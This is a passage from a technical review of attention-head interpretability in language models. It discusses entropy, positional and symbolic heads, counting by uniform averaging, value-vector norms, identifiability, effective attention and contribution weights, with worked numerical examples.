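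In the smaller Qwen3 model, only four of the 448 heads had a normalised entropy above 0.5 on all 11 tasks, and only three stayed below 0.06. The four high-entropy heads were all in the first two layers. Despite their high entropy, they attended selectively in the examples that Chen and colleagues inspected, spreading their weight over tokens throughout the text that seemed relevant to the answer. Disabling them hurt the model more than disabling other small sets of heads did.

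### Rigid and dynamic heads

Averaging a head's entropy also hides how it changes within a text. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rigid to Dynamic*, plotted entropy against query position in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and saw two kinds of curve. In a rigid head, entropy stays below $10^{-5}$ nats throughout the input, so less than a millionth of the weight falls outside the top position. In a dynamic head, entropy varies substantially between queries.

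The same head could be rigid on one input and dynamic on another, so Xu and colleagues argue that software that saves computation by treating the two types differently must reclassify heads for each input. Their comparison of inputs was approximate because they divided the text into segments and summarised the queries and keys in each by their largest and smallest entries. The result is therefore better supported for segments than for individual tokens.

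"Rigid" describes how spread out a head's attention is, not where the weight goes. A head that always attends to the previous token is rigid, and so is the one-word head, whose target nobody can predict. A head can also change type without changing its function. For example, an idealised copy head would be rigid on a text without repeated words and dynamic on a text with many.

The finding is still a reason to be cautious about labels based on a few sentences. Chen and colleagues found stable averages across tasks, but only seven heads met their strict thresholds on every task, so the others could vary considerably.

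### How entropy depends on text length

Longer texts tend to raise entropy, simply because more positions compete for the same total weight. Suppose that the scores that go into softmax never differ by more than some fixed amount $R$. Then no weight can exceed $e^{R}/n$, and it follows that

$$H\ge \log n-R,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{H}{\log n}\to 1 \text{ as } n\to\infty$$

*DashAttention* (2026) calls this limit dispersion, and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) contrasts softmax with α-entmax, a function that can avoid the effect by giving some positions exactly zero weight. At practical lengths, though, the result is weak. If scores differ by up to 10, the bound guarantees only that normalised entropy is at least 0.15 at 128,000 tokens, so a head can stay concentrated even in very long texts.

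Entropy can also jump when a text is longer than those the model saw in training. In *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) studied two models with 1.1 billion parameters, both trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. One used rotary encoding, a common method of encoding positions, and the other had no explicit position encoding. In both, average entropy began to rise sharply at almost the same length at which predictions began to fail. In the model without position encoding, multiplying all attention scores by 1.2 sharpened the attention and let the model handle about 4,000 tokens. This didn't work for the rotary model, so overly diffuse attention can't be the whole explanation there.

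In the model without position encoding, some heads settled at an entropy of about 1 and others at about 10. Wang and colleagues don't state the unit, which matters because 10 nats would mean about 22,000 effective positions, while 10 bits (the unit used with base-2 logarithms) would mean 1,024.

Longer test texts raise a head's entropy, but training on longer sequences lowers it. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares models trained on sequences of different lengths and finds lower entropy in those trained on longer ones, whatever the length of the test text. A difference in entropy between two models may therefore be due to the sequence lengths they were trained on.

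*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) isolates the effect of length within one model by adding earlier text to each passage while keeping its end fixed. The last 16 tokens are the queries at every length from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, so any change in their entropy comes from the added text. The paper takes the absolute change for each query and head before averaging, so that a head that widens does not cancel one that narrows.

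### Tests for a rule

None of these figures shows whether a head attends to relevant positions. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) notes this limit in its own measurements, where lower entropy shows only that attention is more concentrated. It therefore also compares how different training stages of a model rank the same positions by weight. Two stages can have equal entropies and still rank the positions quite differently.

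To find out whether a head follows a rule, researchers need tests that take account of where the weight goes. One option is to compare its weights across sentences. Vig and Belinkov defined attention variability as

$$V=\frac{\sum_x\sum_i\sum_j\left|\alpha_{ij}(x)-\bar\alpha_{ij}\right|}{2\sum_x\sum_i\sum_j\alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

where $x$ runs over the texts and $\bar\alpha_{ij}$ is the average weight from position $i$ to position $j$ over all of them. A value near 0 means that the weights depend on position alone. The GPT-2 head that attends to the previous token scored 0.004. Vig and Belinkov used only the first ten tokens of each sentence, to have enough data for every pair of positions. Their formula covers attention to earlier positions. *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix* (2022) extends it to BERT by including later ones.

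High variability rules out a purely positional rule but doesn't show whether the head follows a rule about content. If their targets fell equally often at every position in a large set of 40-token sentences, the four-word head and a head that picked four words by a strict rule about meaning would both score 0.90. The score also depends on spread. Under the same assumption, the one-word head would score 0.975, and a uniform head would score 0.

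Rearranging the words gives more direct evidence of whether a head's attention depends on content. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) call a head positional on a given input if its scores stay in place when the keys are rearranged, and symbolic if the scores move with the keys. They gave Gemma-2-2B a list of 256 people and their favourite colours, followed by a question about one person. They swapped two blocks of the list and compared the average attention weight on the two positions before and after the swap.

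For example, suppose a head gives the two blocks average weights of 0.006 and 0.001. If the weights are unchanged after the swap, the content had no effect on them and the head's positional score is 1. If they are now 0.001 and 0.006, the weights have moved with the words and the symbolic score is 1. Both scores are cosine similarities, which measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Heads in the early layers tended to be positional, and those in late layers more symbolic.

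Urrutia and colleagues also proved that a head can be both nearly positional and nearly symbolic only if its attention is close to uniform. High scores on both therefore identify a broad head with a very simple rule. For scattered heads, a high symbolic score would be more interesting, because it would show that the attention weights depend on the words, even if nobody can say what those words have in common.

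Middling scores are harder to interpret. A head that attends to the most recent occurrence of the current word, for example, uses both content and position, so it is neither purely positional nor purely symbolic. One prompt about names and colours is also a narrow basis for describing a head. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026), a follow-up, defines both scores as averages over a set of inputs.

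Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, test a different rule, namely that a head has fixed preferences between words. For each pair of token types $s$ and $t$, they average the attention that $s$ gives to $t$ in texts where both occur, and call the result $W_{st}$. If no type occurs twice in a text, their prediction for that text is

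$$\hat A_{st}=\frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'}W_{st'}}$$

where the sum covers the types present. If the averages for the three types in a short text are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, for instance, the predicted weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Adler and colleagues then combine these weights with each type's average value vector and compare the result with the head's actual output. A large deviation means that the head is responding to something specific to the text, either in where it attends or in the values it collects.

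When Adler and colleagues ranked heads by how far their attention deviates from fixed word preferences, the highest-ranked heads included some already known to learn from examples in the prompt and others that track positions or content. So many of the heads that deviate most follow other rules that people can state. Deviation also develops during training. Early on, replacing the attention of every head in three Pythia models with its average behaviour did not make predictions worse, but later it did.

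Finally, a comparison with a randomly initialised model shows which patterns come from training. Mareček and Rosa also built their phrase trees from the attention of an untrained encoder. On English sentences, these trees had an F1 score of 22.3%, compared with about 33% for the trained encoders and 26.8% for a fixed tree shape that ignores the words. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to find each word's grammatical parent from BERT's attention weights and standard word vectors. It was right for 77% of words, far more than when the attention came from a BERT whose weights were random apart from its word and position vectors. Both comparisons pool all the heads, so they don't show whether any particular scattered head differs from an untrained one.

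Broad attention may be left over from the start of training. If a model's initial scores are all close to zero, softmax gives nearly uniform attention weights. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with about 570 million parameters from scratch, entropy generally fell in the early stages, but every head in the first layer kept a normalised entropy close to 1 throughout. So concentrated attention is better evidence than broad attention that training has shaped a head's weights. A head that stays broad may still be useful, since later layers can learn to rely on the average it supplies.

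## What a head can compute by averaging many positions

A broad head returns something close to the average of the value vectors in a text. The average preserves what many words have in common, such as their language or subject, but doesn't identify any single word. A plausible purpose of broad attention is to detect these shared properties, because one word is often weak evidence about a whole text.

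### Proportions

If a head gives all $n$ positions the same weight, its output is the mean of their value vectors:

$$o=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}v_j$$

Suppose that one direction in the space of value vectors stands for a feature, such as "German word", and let $f$ be a vector of length 1 in that direction. In a text of 40 tokens, six tokens carry the feature, so $v_j\cdot f=1$ for those six and 0 for the other 34. Then

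$$o\cdot f=\frac{6\times 1+34\times 0}{40}=0.15$$

The feature appears in the head's output at strength 0.15, which is the share of tokens that have it. If the attention weights are unequal, the strength is the total weight on those tokens, so a head that attends only roughly uniformly still gives a rough proportion.

A neuron in the feed-forward network can test whether this number exceeds a threshold. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, subtracts the threshold and, in a common design, outputs zero if the result is negative. With a threshold of 0.10, a neuron that reads $f$ would output 0.05 for this text and zero for a text in which only 5% of the tokens were German. Other neurons could read other directions in the same mean, such as those for legal vocabulary or past-tense verbs, and together the neurons would summarize the text.

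Averaging is most useful when each token is an unreliable cue. Suppose the tokens in a legal text carry a "legal" feature with an average strength of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.3. A head that attends to one token gets a signal smaller than the noise. If the variation is independent between tokens, the mean of 100 tokens still has a signal of 0.1, but its noise falls to $0.3/\sqrt{100}=0.03$.

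The mean also loses information. Reordering the value vectors doesn't change it, so if those vectors depend only on the tokens, "a red car hit a blue van" and "a blue car hit a red van" give the same output. The mean contains red, blue, car and van, but not which colour goes with which vehicle. This loss is smaller in higher layers, where the vector at "car" may already include the colour. The mean also doesn't separate the number of tokens carrying a feature from its strength, since six tokens at full strength add as much as 12 at half strength.

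### Shared and individual content

The length of the mean depends on how similar the value vectors are. For $n$ vectors of length 1, with the same cosine $c$ between every pair, it is

$$\lVert o\rVert=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)c}$$

| Number of vectors | Length of mean, cosine 0 | Length of mean, cosine 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.45 |

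The mean of 100 orthogonal unit vectors has length 0.10. If every pair instead has a cosine similarity of 0.2, the mean has length about 0.46, and adding more vectors hardly shortens it.

The difference comes from shared content. A cosine of 0.2 arises if each vector is the sum of a part of length 0.447 that all the vectors share and an individual part of length 0.894 that is orthogonal to everything else. Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged, but the 100 individual parts are orthogonal to each other, so their mean has length 0.089. The shared part therefore goes from half the length of each individual part to five times the length of their mean.

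Content shared by the tokens in a text is informative only if it differs between texts. If every token in every text had the same component, the mean would always contain it at the same strength, and it would give later layers no information. Many small attention weights can also add unwanted drift to a head's output, so averaging over many positions isn't necessarily useful.

### From proportions to counts

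Counting is a demanding test of averaging because it needs exact numbers. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues proved in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) that one layer with one uniform head can count the occurrences of a token exactly if each token type has its own orthogonal direction. All the head's queries and keys are zero, so it gives every position equal weight. For the sequence "a a b b a c c d a", the mean is then a histogram with a at 4/9, b and c at 2/9 each, and d at 1/9. The residual connection preserves the last token, here a, and the feed-forward network uses it to select that token's entry.

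The fractions alone don't determine the counts. If the sequence appears twice in a row, every count doubles but the mean stays the same. Yehudai and colleagues point out that information about position can make the counts recoverable. For example, if the value vector at the last of 40 positions carries a marker of strength 1, the marker has strength 1/40, or 0.025, in the mean. Dividing the fraction 0.15 by 0.025 gives the count of six.

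A larger problem is that a vector with $d$ entries has room for at most $d$ orthogonal directions. Yehudai and colleagues proved that when there are at least $2d$ token types, the histogram method's error on some inputs grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. BERT-base has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, but each head's value vectors have only 64 entries, so one head can't keep an exact histogram of words. It could keep proportions for a few dozen broad classes.

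Their experiments fit this account. They trained small transformers with vectors of 16, 32 or 64 numbers to count tokens from vocabularies of 16 to 512 types. Errors grew with the vocabulary until the models did no better than guessing the average count, though models with wider vectors could handle larger vocabularies before their accuracy fell. The experiments measured accuracy, not attention, so they don't show whether the trained models used uniform heads.

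In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) did examine the attention weights. They trained models with one layer and one head to replace each token in a sequence with the number of times it occurs, so that "A B D D B B" becomes "1 3 2 2 3 3". The sequences had 10 tokens drawn from 32 types. In one version of the model, the attention weights were learned but could not depend on the tokens. Training brought them close to uniform, with a weight of about 0.16 from each position to itself and about 0.09 to every other position. This model reached 100% accuracy.

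Behrens and colleagues tested how the feed-forward network used the average by giving it artificial mixtures of three token vectors. The predicted count depended mainly on how much of the mixture came from the token that also arrived through the residual connection. The network was therefore extracting that token's share, much as in the histogram method. Their construction for this strategy needs a neuron for every token type because the network has to detect each type separately.

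That version could not attend by content. When Behrens and colleagues allowed ordinary attention, the head gave more weight to identical tokens, and accuracy was 99.47%. When they also added a special token at the start of the sequence, a model with only two neurons in its feed-forward network reached 99.9%. In that model, the weight on the start token varied with the count, so the network could read the count from the start token's direction alone. Near-uniform averaging is thus one solution that training can find, but a head with access to content may do something else.

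Heads that link copies of a word, like those Mareček and Rosa found in translation encoders, could in principle also count those copies. If a word occurs $c$ times, such a head gives each copy a weight of $1/c$. The average of identical vectors doesn't depend on $c$, but a marker on only one copy would appear in the head's output at strength $1/c$. Yehudai and colleagues also describe this method, and prove that the feed-forward network needs a width proportional to the length of the text to convert $1/c$ into $c$ precisely enough.

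### How to show that a head averages for a purpose

Clark and colleagues hypothesized that BERT's broad heads produce a "bag-of-vectors" representation. Their entropy measurements show that these heads attend broadly, but don't show whether the model depends on the heads' output.

To support the hypothesis for a particular head, researchers would first need to show that its output predicts some aggregate property of the text, such as the proportion of German words. This is weak evidence by itself, because even a head with random value matrices returns a mean from which a trained classifier could often recover that proportion. The head's output should therefore predict the property better than an untrained head's does. Researchers would then need to change the aggregate in the head's output, without changing anything else, and show that the model's answer changes accordingly. Finally, they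 would need to find later components that use the aggregate and show that disabling them removes the effect.

A counting failure illustrates the gap between the first test and the other two. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five Llama and Qwen models to count how often a word appeared in a list of ten identical words. The last token's attention over the list had an average entropy of 2.04 to 2.17 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten positions. In Llama-3.2-1B, a linear probe (a simple regression trained on the model's internal vectors) recovered the count almost perfectly after every layer, yet the model answered "8". Venkatesh traced the error to a feed-forward block near the end of the model, which replaced the leading candidate, "12", with "8".

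The probe may also have been detecting the last token's position rather than the number of copies of the word. Its training prompts contained 3 to 15 copies and were otherwise the same, so each extra copy moved the last token one position along, and a probe that detected only position would have scored just as well.

Models can also acquire information long before they depend on it. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) studied a neuron in the small model Pythia 70M that is active on German text. Early in training, it distinguished German from English with an F1 score of 0.9. Soon afterwards, fixing it at its average value for English raised the model's loss (its prediction error) on German text by only 0.4%, but later in training the increase was over 10%. The neuron directly raised the probability of common German tokens, and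 neurons in later layers that complete German phrases had come to rely on it. Another 228 neurons were good German detectors at some point in training, but disabling most of them had no noticeable effect.

An average over many positions preserves information about which language a text is in, and the neuron shows that a model can make heavy use of that information. But Quirke and colleagues intervened on neurons rather than heads, so their results don't establish that the information came from broad heads.

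### Counting characters in a line

The most complete evidence comes from predicting line breaks in ordinary text where every line has a maximum width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line already contains.

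Several heads in the first layer contribute to the count. Each attends to a line break for a certain number of tokens after it, then spreads its attention over a range of recent tokens. The heads switch at different distances, so the weight each gives to the break indicates roughly how many tokens ago the line began. The heads' output matrices convert this into characters at about four per token, and correct the estimate if the tokens in range are longer or shorter than average.

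Suppose a hypothetical head attends to the line break for the first 8 tokens and can then spread its attention over 16. Once the break receives no weight, the line must be at least 24 tokens long, and the head's output represents about 96 characters, or four per token. If the tokens in range average five characters, the output shifts towards a higher count. No single token could supply this correction, because it depends on an average over many tokens.

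The combined output of five first-layer heads accounted for 93% of the variation in the true count ($R^2 = 0.93$), and that of 11 heads from the first two layers accounted for 97%. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model used the count. Removing the small part of the internal vectors that represents it greatly affected predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a text whose last line had 42 characters, substituting the average representation of a different count changed whether the model broke the line. They also found later heads that compare the count with the line width and respond when the two are close.

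In a further experiment, the string "@@", which marks positions in files that record code changes, drew some of these heads' attention away from the previous line break. Inserting it into ordinary prose disrupted the model's prediction of the next break. Across 180 two-character insertions, those that drew more attention away from the previous break also tended to affect the prediction more.

This case nearly passes all three tests, but Gurnee and colleagues edited the count after several heads had contributed to it, rather than in one head's output. The heads also attend broadly over only part of a line, and they work as a group. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small model as it learned the same task. Removing the count had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the representation formed, so the count is less likely to be a by-product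 of random initial weights.

Line breaks may be an unusually clean example. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar representations of bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. The representations were clean where the quantity could be computed locally from a token's identity, but more complicated or incoherent where the model had to combine information across positions, which is where averaging would be useful.

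### What happens without the small weights

Software that speeds up language models often discards all but the largest attention weights, and any resulting loss of accuracy is evidence that the small weights do more than add noise. Chen, Sadhukhan and colleagues (2024) found in *MagicPIG* that keeping only the top-weighted tokens preserved accuracy when the model had to retrieve a fact from a long text, but accuracy fell severely when it had to list the text's most common words. In texts of 16,000 tokens, the top 20% of tokens sometimes held only 70% to 80% of the weight.

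They also drew tokens at random, with probabilities equal to the attention weights, and averaged the value vectors of the tokens drawn. This gives an unbiased estimate of the full average. This sampling preserved accuracy on both kinds of task, even with only about 32 different tokens out of 16,000. A sample that small would usually miss any particular token with a small weight, so the model seems to have depended on what the lightly weighted tokens had in common, as one would expect if it was using an average.

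*Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) found a similar weakness in a model adapted to attend to selected blocks of text. With 128,000 tokens of input, accuracy fell most on the subtask of extracting frequent words, from 45.00% to 26.67%. On other tasks, a small fraction of the tokens is enough. *Kascade* (2025) restricted Llama-3.1-8B's attention to the top 2.5% of tokens and matched its full accuracy on questions that require several facts. Its software still uses full attention in the first layer, and Chen, Sadhukhan and colleagues note that earlier methods usually left the first two layers unchanged to maintain accuracy. These comparisons concern whole layers or models, so they can't show which broad heads matter.

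*Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (2019) replaced the learned attention in one BERT layer at a time with uniform attention, then measured how well that layer's vectors predicted recordings of brain activity. The predictions got worse for deep layers other than the last, but improved for shallow layers with contexts of up to 25 words. In those shallow layers, a plain average evidently retained the information relevant to the recordings. BERT wasn't trained to predict brain activity, though, so the improvement doesn't mean that BERT itself would work better with uniform attention.

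### Translation heads that could choose their sparsity

A softmax head can't give any position a weight of exactly zero, so some of its breadth might be a side effect of the formula. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (Correia, Niculae and Martins, 2019) removed this constraint by replacing softmax with α-entmax, which can assign exact zeros, and learned a separate α for each head. The function behaves like softmax when α is near 1 and is much sparser when α is near 2. The paper's translation models each had 144 heads, with 48 in the encoder, 48 in the decoder and 48 connecting the two.

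In the encoder of the English–German model, the learned values formed two groups, one near 2 and one between 1 and 1.5. Correia and colleagues also counted how many tokens received non-zero weight and found a clear peak at fully dense attention, where every token received some. They present this as a histogram of heads across all the validation sentences, which suggests that a substantial group of heads was dense but doesn't give an exact number. Heads in the last layers tended to be denser than those in the first, unlike in BERT, where the broadest heads are mostly in the lower layers.

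Correia and colleagues suggest that entirely sparse transformers may be suboptimal, though their translation scores only partly support this. On English–German, by far the largest dataset, the adaptive model scored 26.93 BLEU, compared with 26.02 for softmax and 25.89 for a model with α fixed at 1.5. But the fixed model scored slightly higher than the adaptive one on Japanese–English and Romanian–English.

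Dense attention is harder to dismiss as an artefact of softmax when heads are free to become sparse. But a dense head isn't necessarily useful, because a head with little effect on the translation would get little training signal to adjust its α. Most of the heads plotted during training became denser at first, and some turned sparse only after about a thousand steps, so an unimportant head might have stayed dense.

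Dense attention, which gives every token some weight, can still concentrate on one token. One encoder head learned an α of 1.05, which makes it almost the same as softmax. When the current token was a question word and the sentence ended in a question mark, the head put an average of 99.5% of its weight on the question mark, so its output was almost entirely that token's value vector. By contrast, a very sparse head with an α of 1.91 often divided its weight among two or three pieces of the same word. This averaging probably has a purpose, since combining the pieces gives later layers a representation of the whole word.

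## How value vectors change what attention weights mean

A heatmap shows a head's attention weights but not the value vectors they multiply. A word with little weight can still supply much of the output, as "yesterday" did in the example "vines burned yesterday". Depending on the value vectors, two different sets of weights can also produce the same output, and value vectors that point in opposing directions can cancel each other. In a scattered head, some faint cells may therefore affect the output while some bright ones hardly change it.

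### Weighting by length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how much a position adds to a head's output by the length of the vector it adds:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)\rVert=\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert,\qquad f(x_j)=(x_jW_V+b_V)\,W_O$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after the output projection, and $b_V$ is a constant vector that BERT adds to every value vector. They applied the measure to BERT-base, using the same Wikipedia passages as Clark and colleagues. In the average head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths was 22% of their mean, so for most tokens the weight indicates the contribution fairly well. But in the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

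The measure mattered most for special tokens. Clark and colleagues had found that BERT heads give SEP a great deal of weight, and they suspected that this happens when there is nothing useful to collect. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors from SEP, CLS, commas and full stops generally contributed little despite their large weights. The more weight SEP received, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. These results support Clark and colleagues' suspicion and show that a bright vertical stripe in a BERT heatmap can mark a token that contributes almost nothing.

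Common words also had shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank (1 for the most common word) and its vector length was 0.75, but the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT thus reduces the influence of words such as "the" and "of" mainly through their value vectors. When a scattered head's heatmap has bright cells for such words, it probably overstates their effect.

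In translation, accounting for vector length makes it clearer that attention heads match words with their translations. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German–English system and examined the heads through which its decoder attends to the source sentence. Earlier studies had matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight, and the results were noisy. Choosing the source word with the longest weighted vector instead reduced the alignment error rate in the best layer from 29.8 to 25.0, averaged over five training runs. (These figures are for aligning source words with the word that the decoder has just received. For the word it is about to produce, the error fell from 47.7 to 41.4.) Two standard alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0. The weights were misleading partly because the end-of-sentence token often got much of the weight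 but had a short vector.

The best layer also had the largest average contributions, so researchers could have picked it without knowing the correct alignments. But these heads connect the decoder to the encoder, while the scattered heads that Mareček and Rosa reported were inside the encoder. Most rows in their heatmaps were also very peaked. If one position has 95% of the weight, its vector must be 19 times shorter than the others before their combined contribution can match it. So vector length will rarely change which word dominates such a row, unless that word is a special token or a punctuation mark.

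### Different weights with the same output

Suppose a text has three tokens whose value vectors have a single entry each: 1, 0 and −1. Weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 give an output of 0.2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The two heatmap rows look different, but later parts of the model receive only the output, which is the same in both cases.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this happens whenever a text is long enough relative to the value vectors. Take a text of 128 tokens and a BERT head, whose value vectors have 64 entries. Changing each weight by an amount $\delta_j$ leaves the output as it was, and keeps the total weight at 1, if

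$$\sum_{j=1}^{128}\delta_j v_j=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{j=1}^{128}\delta_j=0$$

The first condition is 64 equations, one for each entry of the value vectors, and the second adds one more. With 128 unknowns and at most 65 independent equations, there are at least 63 independent directions in which the weights can change while still meeting both conditions. For a text of 512 tokens, there are at least 447.

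The new weights also can't be negative. Softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough step in any free direction keeps them all positive. The weights being reduced limit the size of the step, since a weight of 0.001 can fall by at most 0.001. A very peaked head's weights often can't change much, although they can change more if the value vector of the favoured token happens to be an average of the others. If a text has 65 tokens or fewer, a BERT head's weights are normally unique, so the problem doesn't arise for a heatmap of one short sentence.

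Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof doesn't account for how a head computes its weights. If a head's queries and keys have 64 entries each, its table of scores can have at most 64 independent rows, however long the text is. They trained a small model to classify film reviews. For each of a sample of reviews with 66 to 128 tokens, they built 1,000 alternative sets of weights that would have left the output unchanged. Every set required more than 64 independent rows of scores, so the head could not have produced it.

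Randomly built alternatives would almost never meet such a strict condition, so the experiment doesn't rule out reachable alternatives, and Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that weights can still be non-unique. Counting dimensions supports their main point, though. If the keys are fixed, varying the 64 entries of one query produces at most a 64-dimensional family of weights. The alternatives with the same output typically form a 63-dimensional family. Both lie in the 127-dimensional space of 128 weights that sum to 1, where families of these sizes normally meet only at isolated points. Small changes in a head's query therefore can't usually move it from its actual weights to equivalent ones. Even so, the proof shows that part of the pattern in a long row has no effect on the output.

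### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the component of each row of attention weights that the value vectors cancel completely. They call the remaining component, which is perpendicular to the removed one, effective attention. Using it in place of the original weights gives exactly the same output. Sun and Marasović (2021) explain how to compute it in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*. A singular value decomposition of the value vectors (a standard way to break a matrix into independent directions) finds the directions that have no effect, and subtracting the row's projection onto them leaves effective attention. This is slow because each of BERT's 144 heads needs its own decomposition for every text.

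In BERT, effective attention matched the raw weights for texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverged from them as texts grew longer. On average, effective attention lacked the large peak on SEP that raw attention had in the middle layers. Brunner and colleagues examined one layer 4 head on a single passage. Its raw weights were concentrated on CLS, SEP and positions near the diagonal. Its effective weights on CLS and SEP were smaller, and the largest effective weight away from the diagonal linked the verb "make" to a related pronoun 48 positions away. Brunner and colleagues warn against generalizing from this one example.

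Sun and Marasović looked for the same effect in five GLUE tasks. They applied Kovaleva and colleagues' image classifier, which sorts heatmaps into five classes, to both raw and effective attention. With effective attention, vertical maps were rarer on every task (on MRPC, their share fell from 31.8% to 13.0%) and block maps were more common on four of the five. But the share of heterogeneous maps, the class closest to scattered heads, changed by less than five percentage points on four tasks and fell from 50.4% to 39.4% on the fifth, sentence similarity. Weights that have no effect therefore don't seem to cause most of the irregular maps in BERT.

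This evidence is limited because the classifier was trained on raw attention maps and may misjudge effective ones, which can contain negative numbers. Some of the changes are also surprisingly large, since the MRPC inputs that Brunner and colleagues used averaged 58 tokens, and the two kinds of attention should normally be identical for inputs of up to 64 tokens. If Sun and Marasović padded their inputs with empty tokens to the 128-token maximum, the padding would have created free directions that the sentences did not have.

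The methods also give different results for CLS. Sun and Marasović found that in the last layer, SEP and punctuation lost weight on most tasks but CLS kept its weight, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues found that CLS contributed little. One possible reason is that Sun and Marasović had fine-tuned BERT to classify texts, which makes the model rely on the vector at CLS.

Negative weights are a drawback if effective attention is meant to be read like ordinary attention. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that people find weights much easier to interpret when they form a probability distribution. They propose an alternative, efficient attention, which also gives the same output but keeps the total at 1. They present it as a true probability distribution, but it can still contain negative numbers, as the three-token text shows. Let the value vectors again be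 1, 0 and −1, and let the weights be 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01:

| Token | Value | Raw weight | Effective attention | Efficient attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.98 | 0.485 | 0.82 |
| Second | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Third | −1 | 0.01 | −0.485 | −0.15 |

All three sets of weights give an output of 0.97. Brunner and colleagues knew that effective attention could be negative and thought the signs might be informative. A more serious problem in this example is that effective attention gives the third token a number as large as the first token's, even though the third token added only −0.01 to the output. This happens because effective attention is the smallest set of weights that would reproduce the output, not a measure of how much each token supplied. It can show that a bright stripe was irrelevant, but it divides credit among tokens poorly.

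Kobayashi and colleagues also object that effective attention removes only what cancels completely, so a position whose vector is very short but not redundant keeps its full weight.

### Direction and contribution weights

Length alone also gives an incomplete picture, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions can add up to nothing. Cunningham and Cirone therefore measure how far each position moves the output in the direction it finally takes. If $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector after the output projection and $o_i$ is the output at position $i$, the contribution weight of position $j$ is

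$$c_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cdot\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

Each contribution is the attention weight times the length of the value vector relative to the output's length, times the cosine of the angle between the vector and the output. Like attention weights, the contributions sum to 1, but a contribution is negative if that angle is more than 90 degrees. The output can be one head's or the whole layer's. If it is the layer's, the contributions of all the heads together sum to 1, so the measure also reflects how much each head matters to its layer.

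As an invented example, suppose a head gives 60% of its weight to the start token and the rest to two words:

| Position | Weight | Value vector | Relative length | Cosine | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.6 | (−0.5, 0) | 0.56 | −0.89 | −0.30 |
| "harvest" | 0.3 | (3, 1) | 3.54 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| "grapes" | 0.1 | (2, 1) | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The weighted vectors are (−0.3, 0), (0.9, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.1), so the output is (0.8, 0.4). The start token has the most weight, but its contribution is −0.30. It cancels part of what the two words add, shortening the output from 1.17 to 0.89. The length-based measure would give the start token a score of 0.30 and "grapes" 0.22, without showing that they work in opposite directions.

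Cunningham and Cirone tested the measure on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. In each layer, they scored every token by its average contribution to its own and later positions, then set the value vectors of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero. With a good measure, zeroing the highest-scoring tokens should do a lot of damage and zeroing the lowest-scoring ones should do little. They compared four scores: the attention weight, the weight times the value vector's length, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute value of the contribution weight.

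On school mathematics problems, contribution weights performed best in every model and at every removal rate, and raw attention weights performed worst. Adding direction improved the results more than any other refinement. The ranking was similar on educational web pages, except in DeepSeek-7B when the researchers removed high-scoring tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, contribution weights also let the researchers remove more tokens before accuracy fell on question-answering and reasoning tests.

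They kept attention sinks in the main tests, because the severe damage from removing them would have obscured the comparison. When they allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. The tests support using contribution weights to rank ordinary tokens, but some of the damage may come from the zeroing itself, as Li and Janson found for heads.

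A second analysis measured which factors account for differences between contributions in Llama-3.1-8B. Cunningham and Cirone fitted simple regressions to five million sampled data points from web text:

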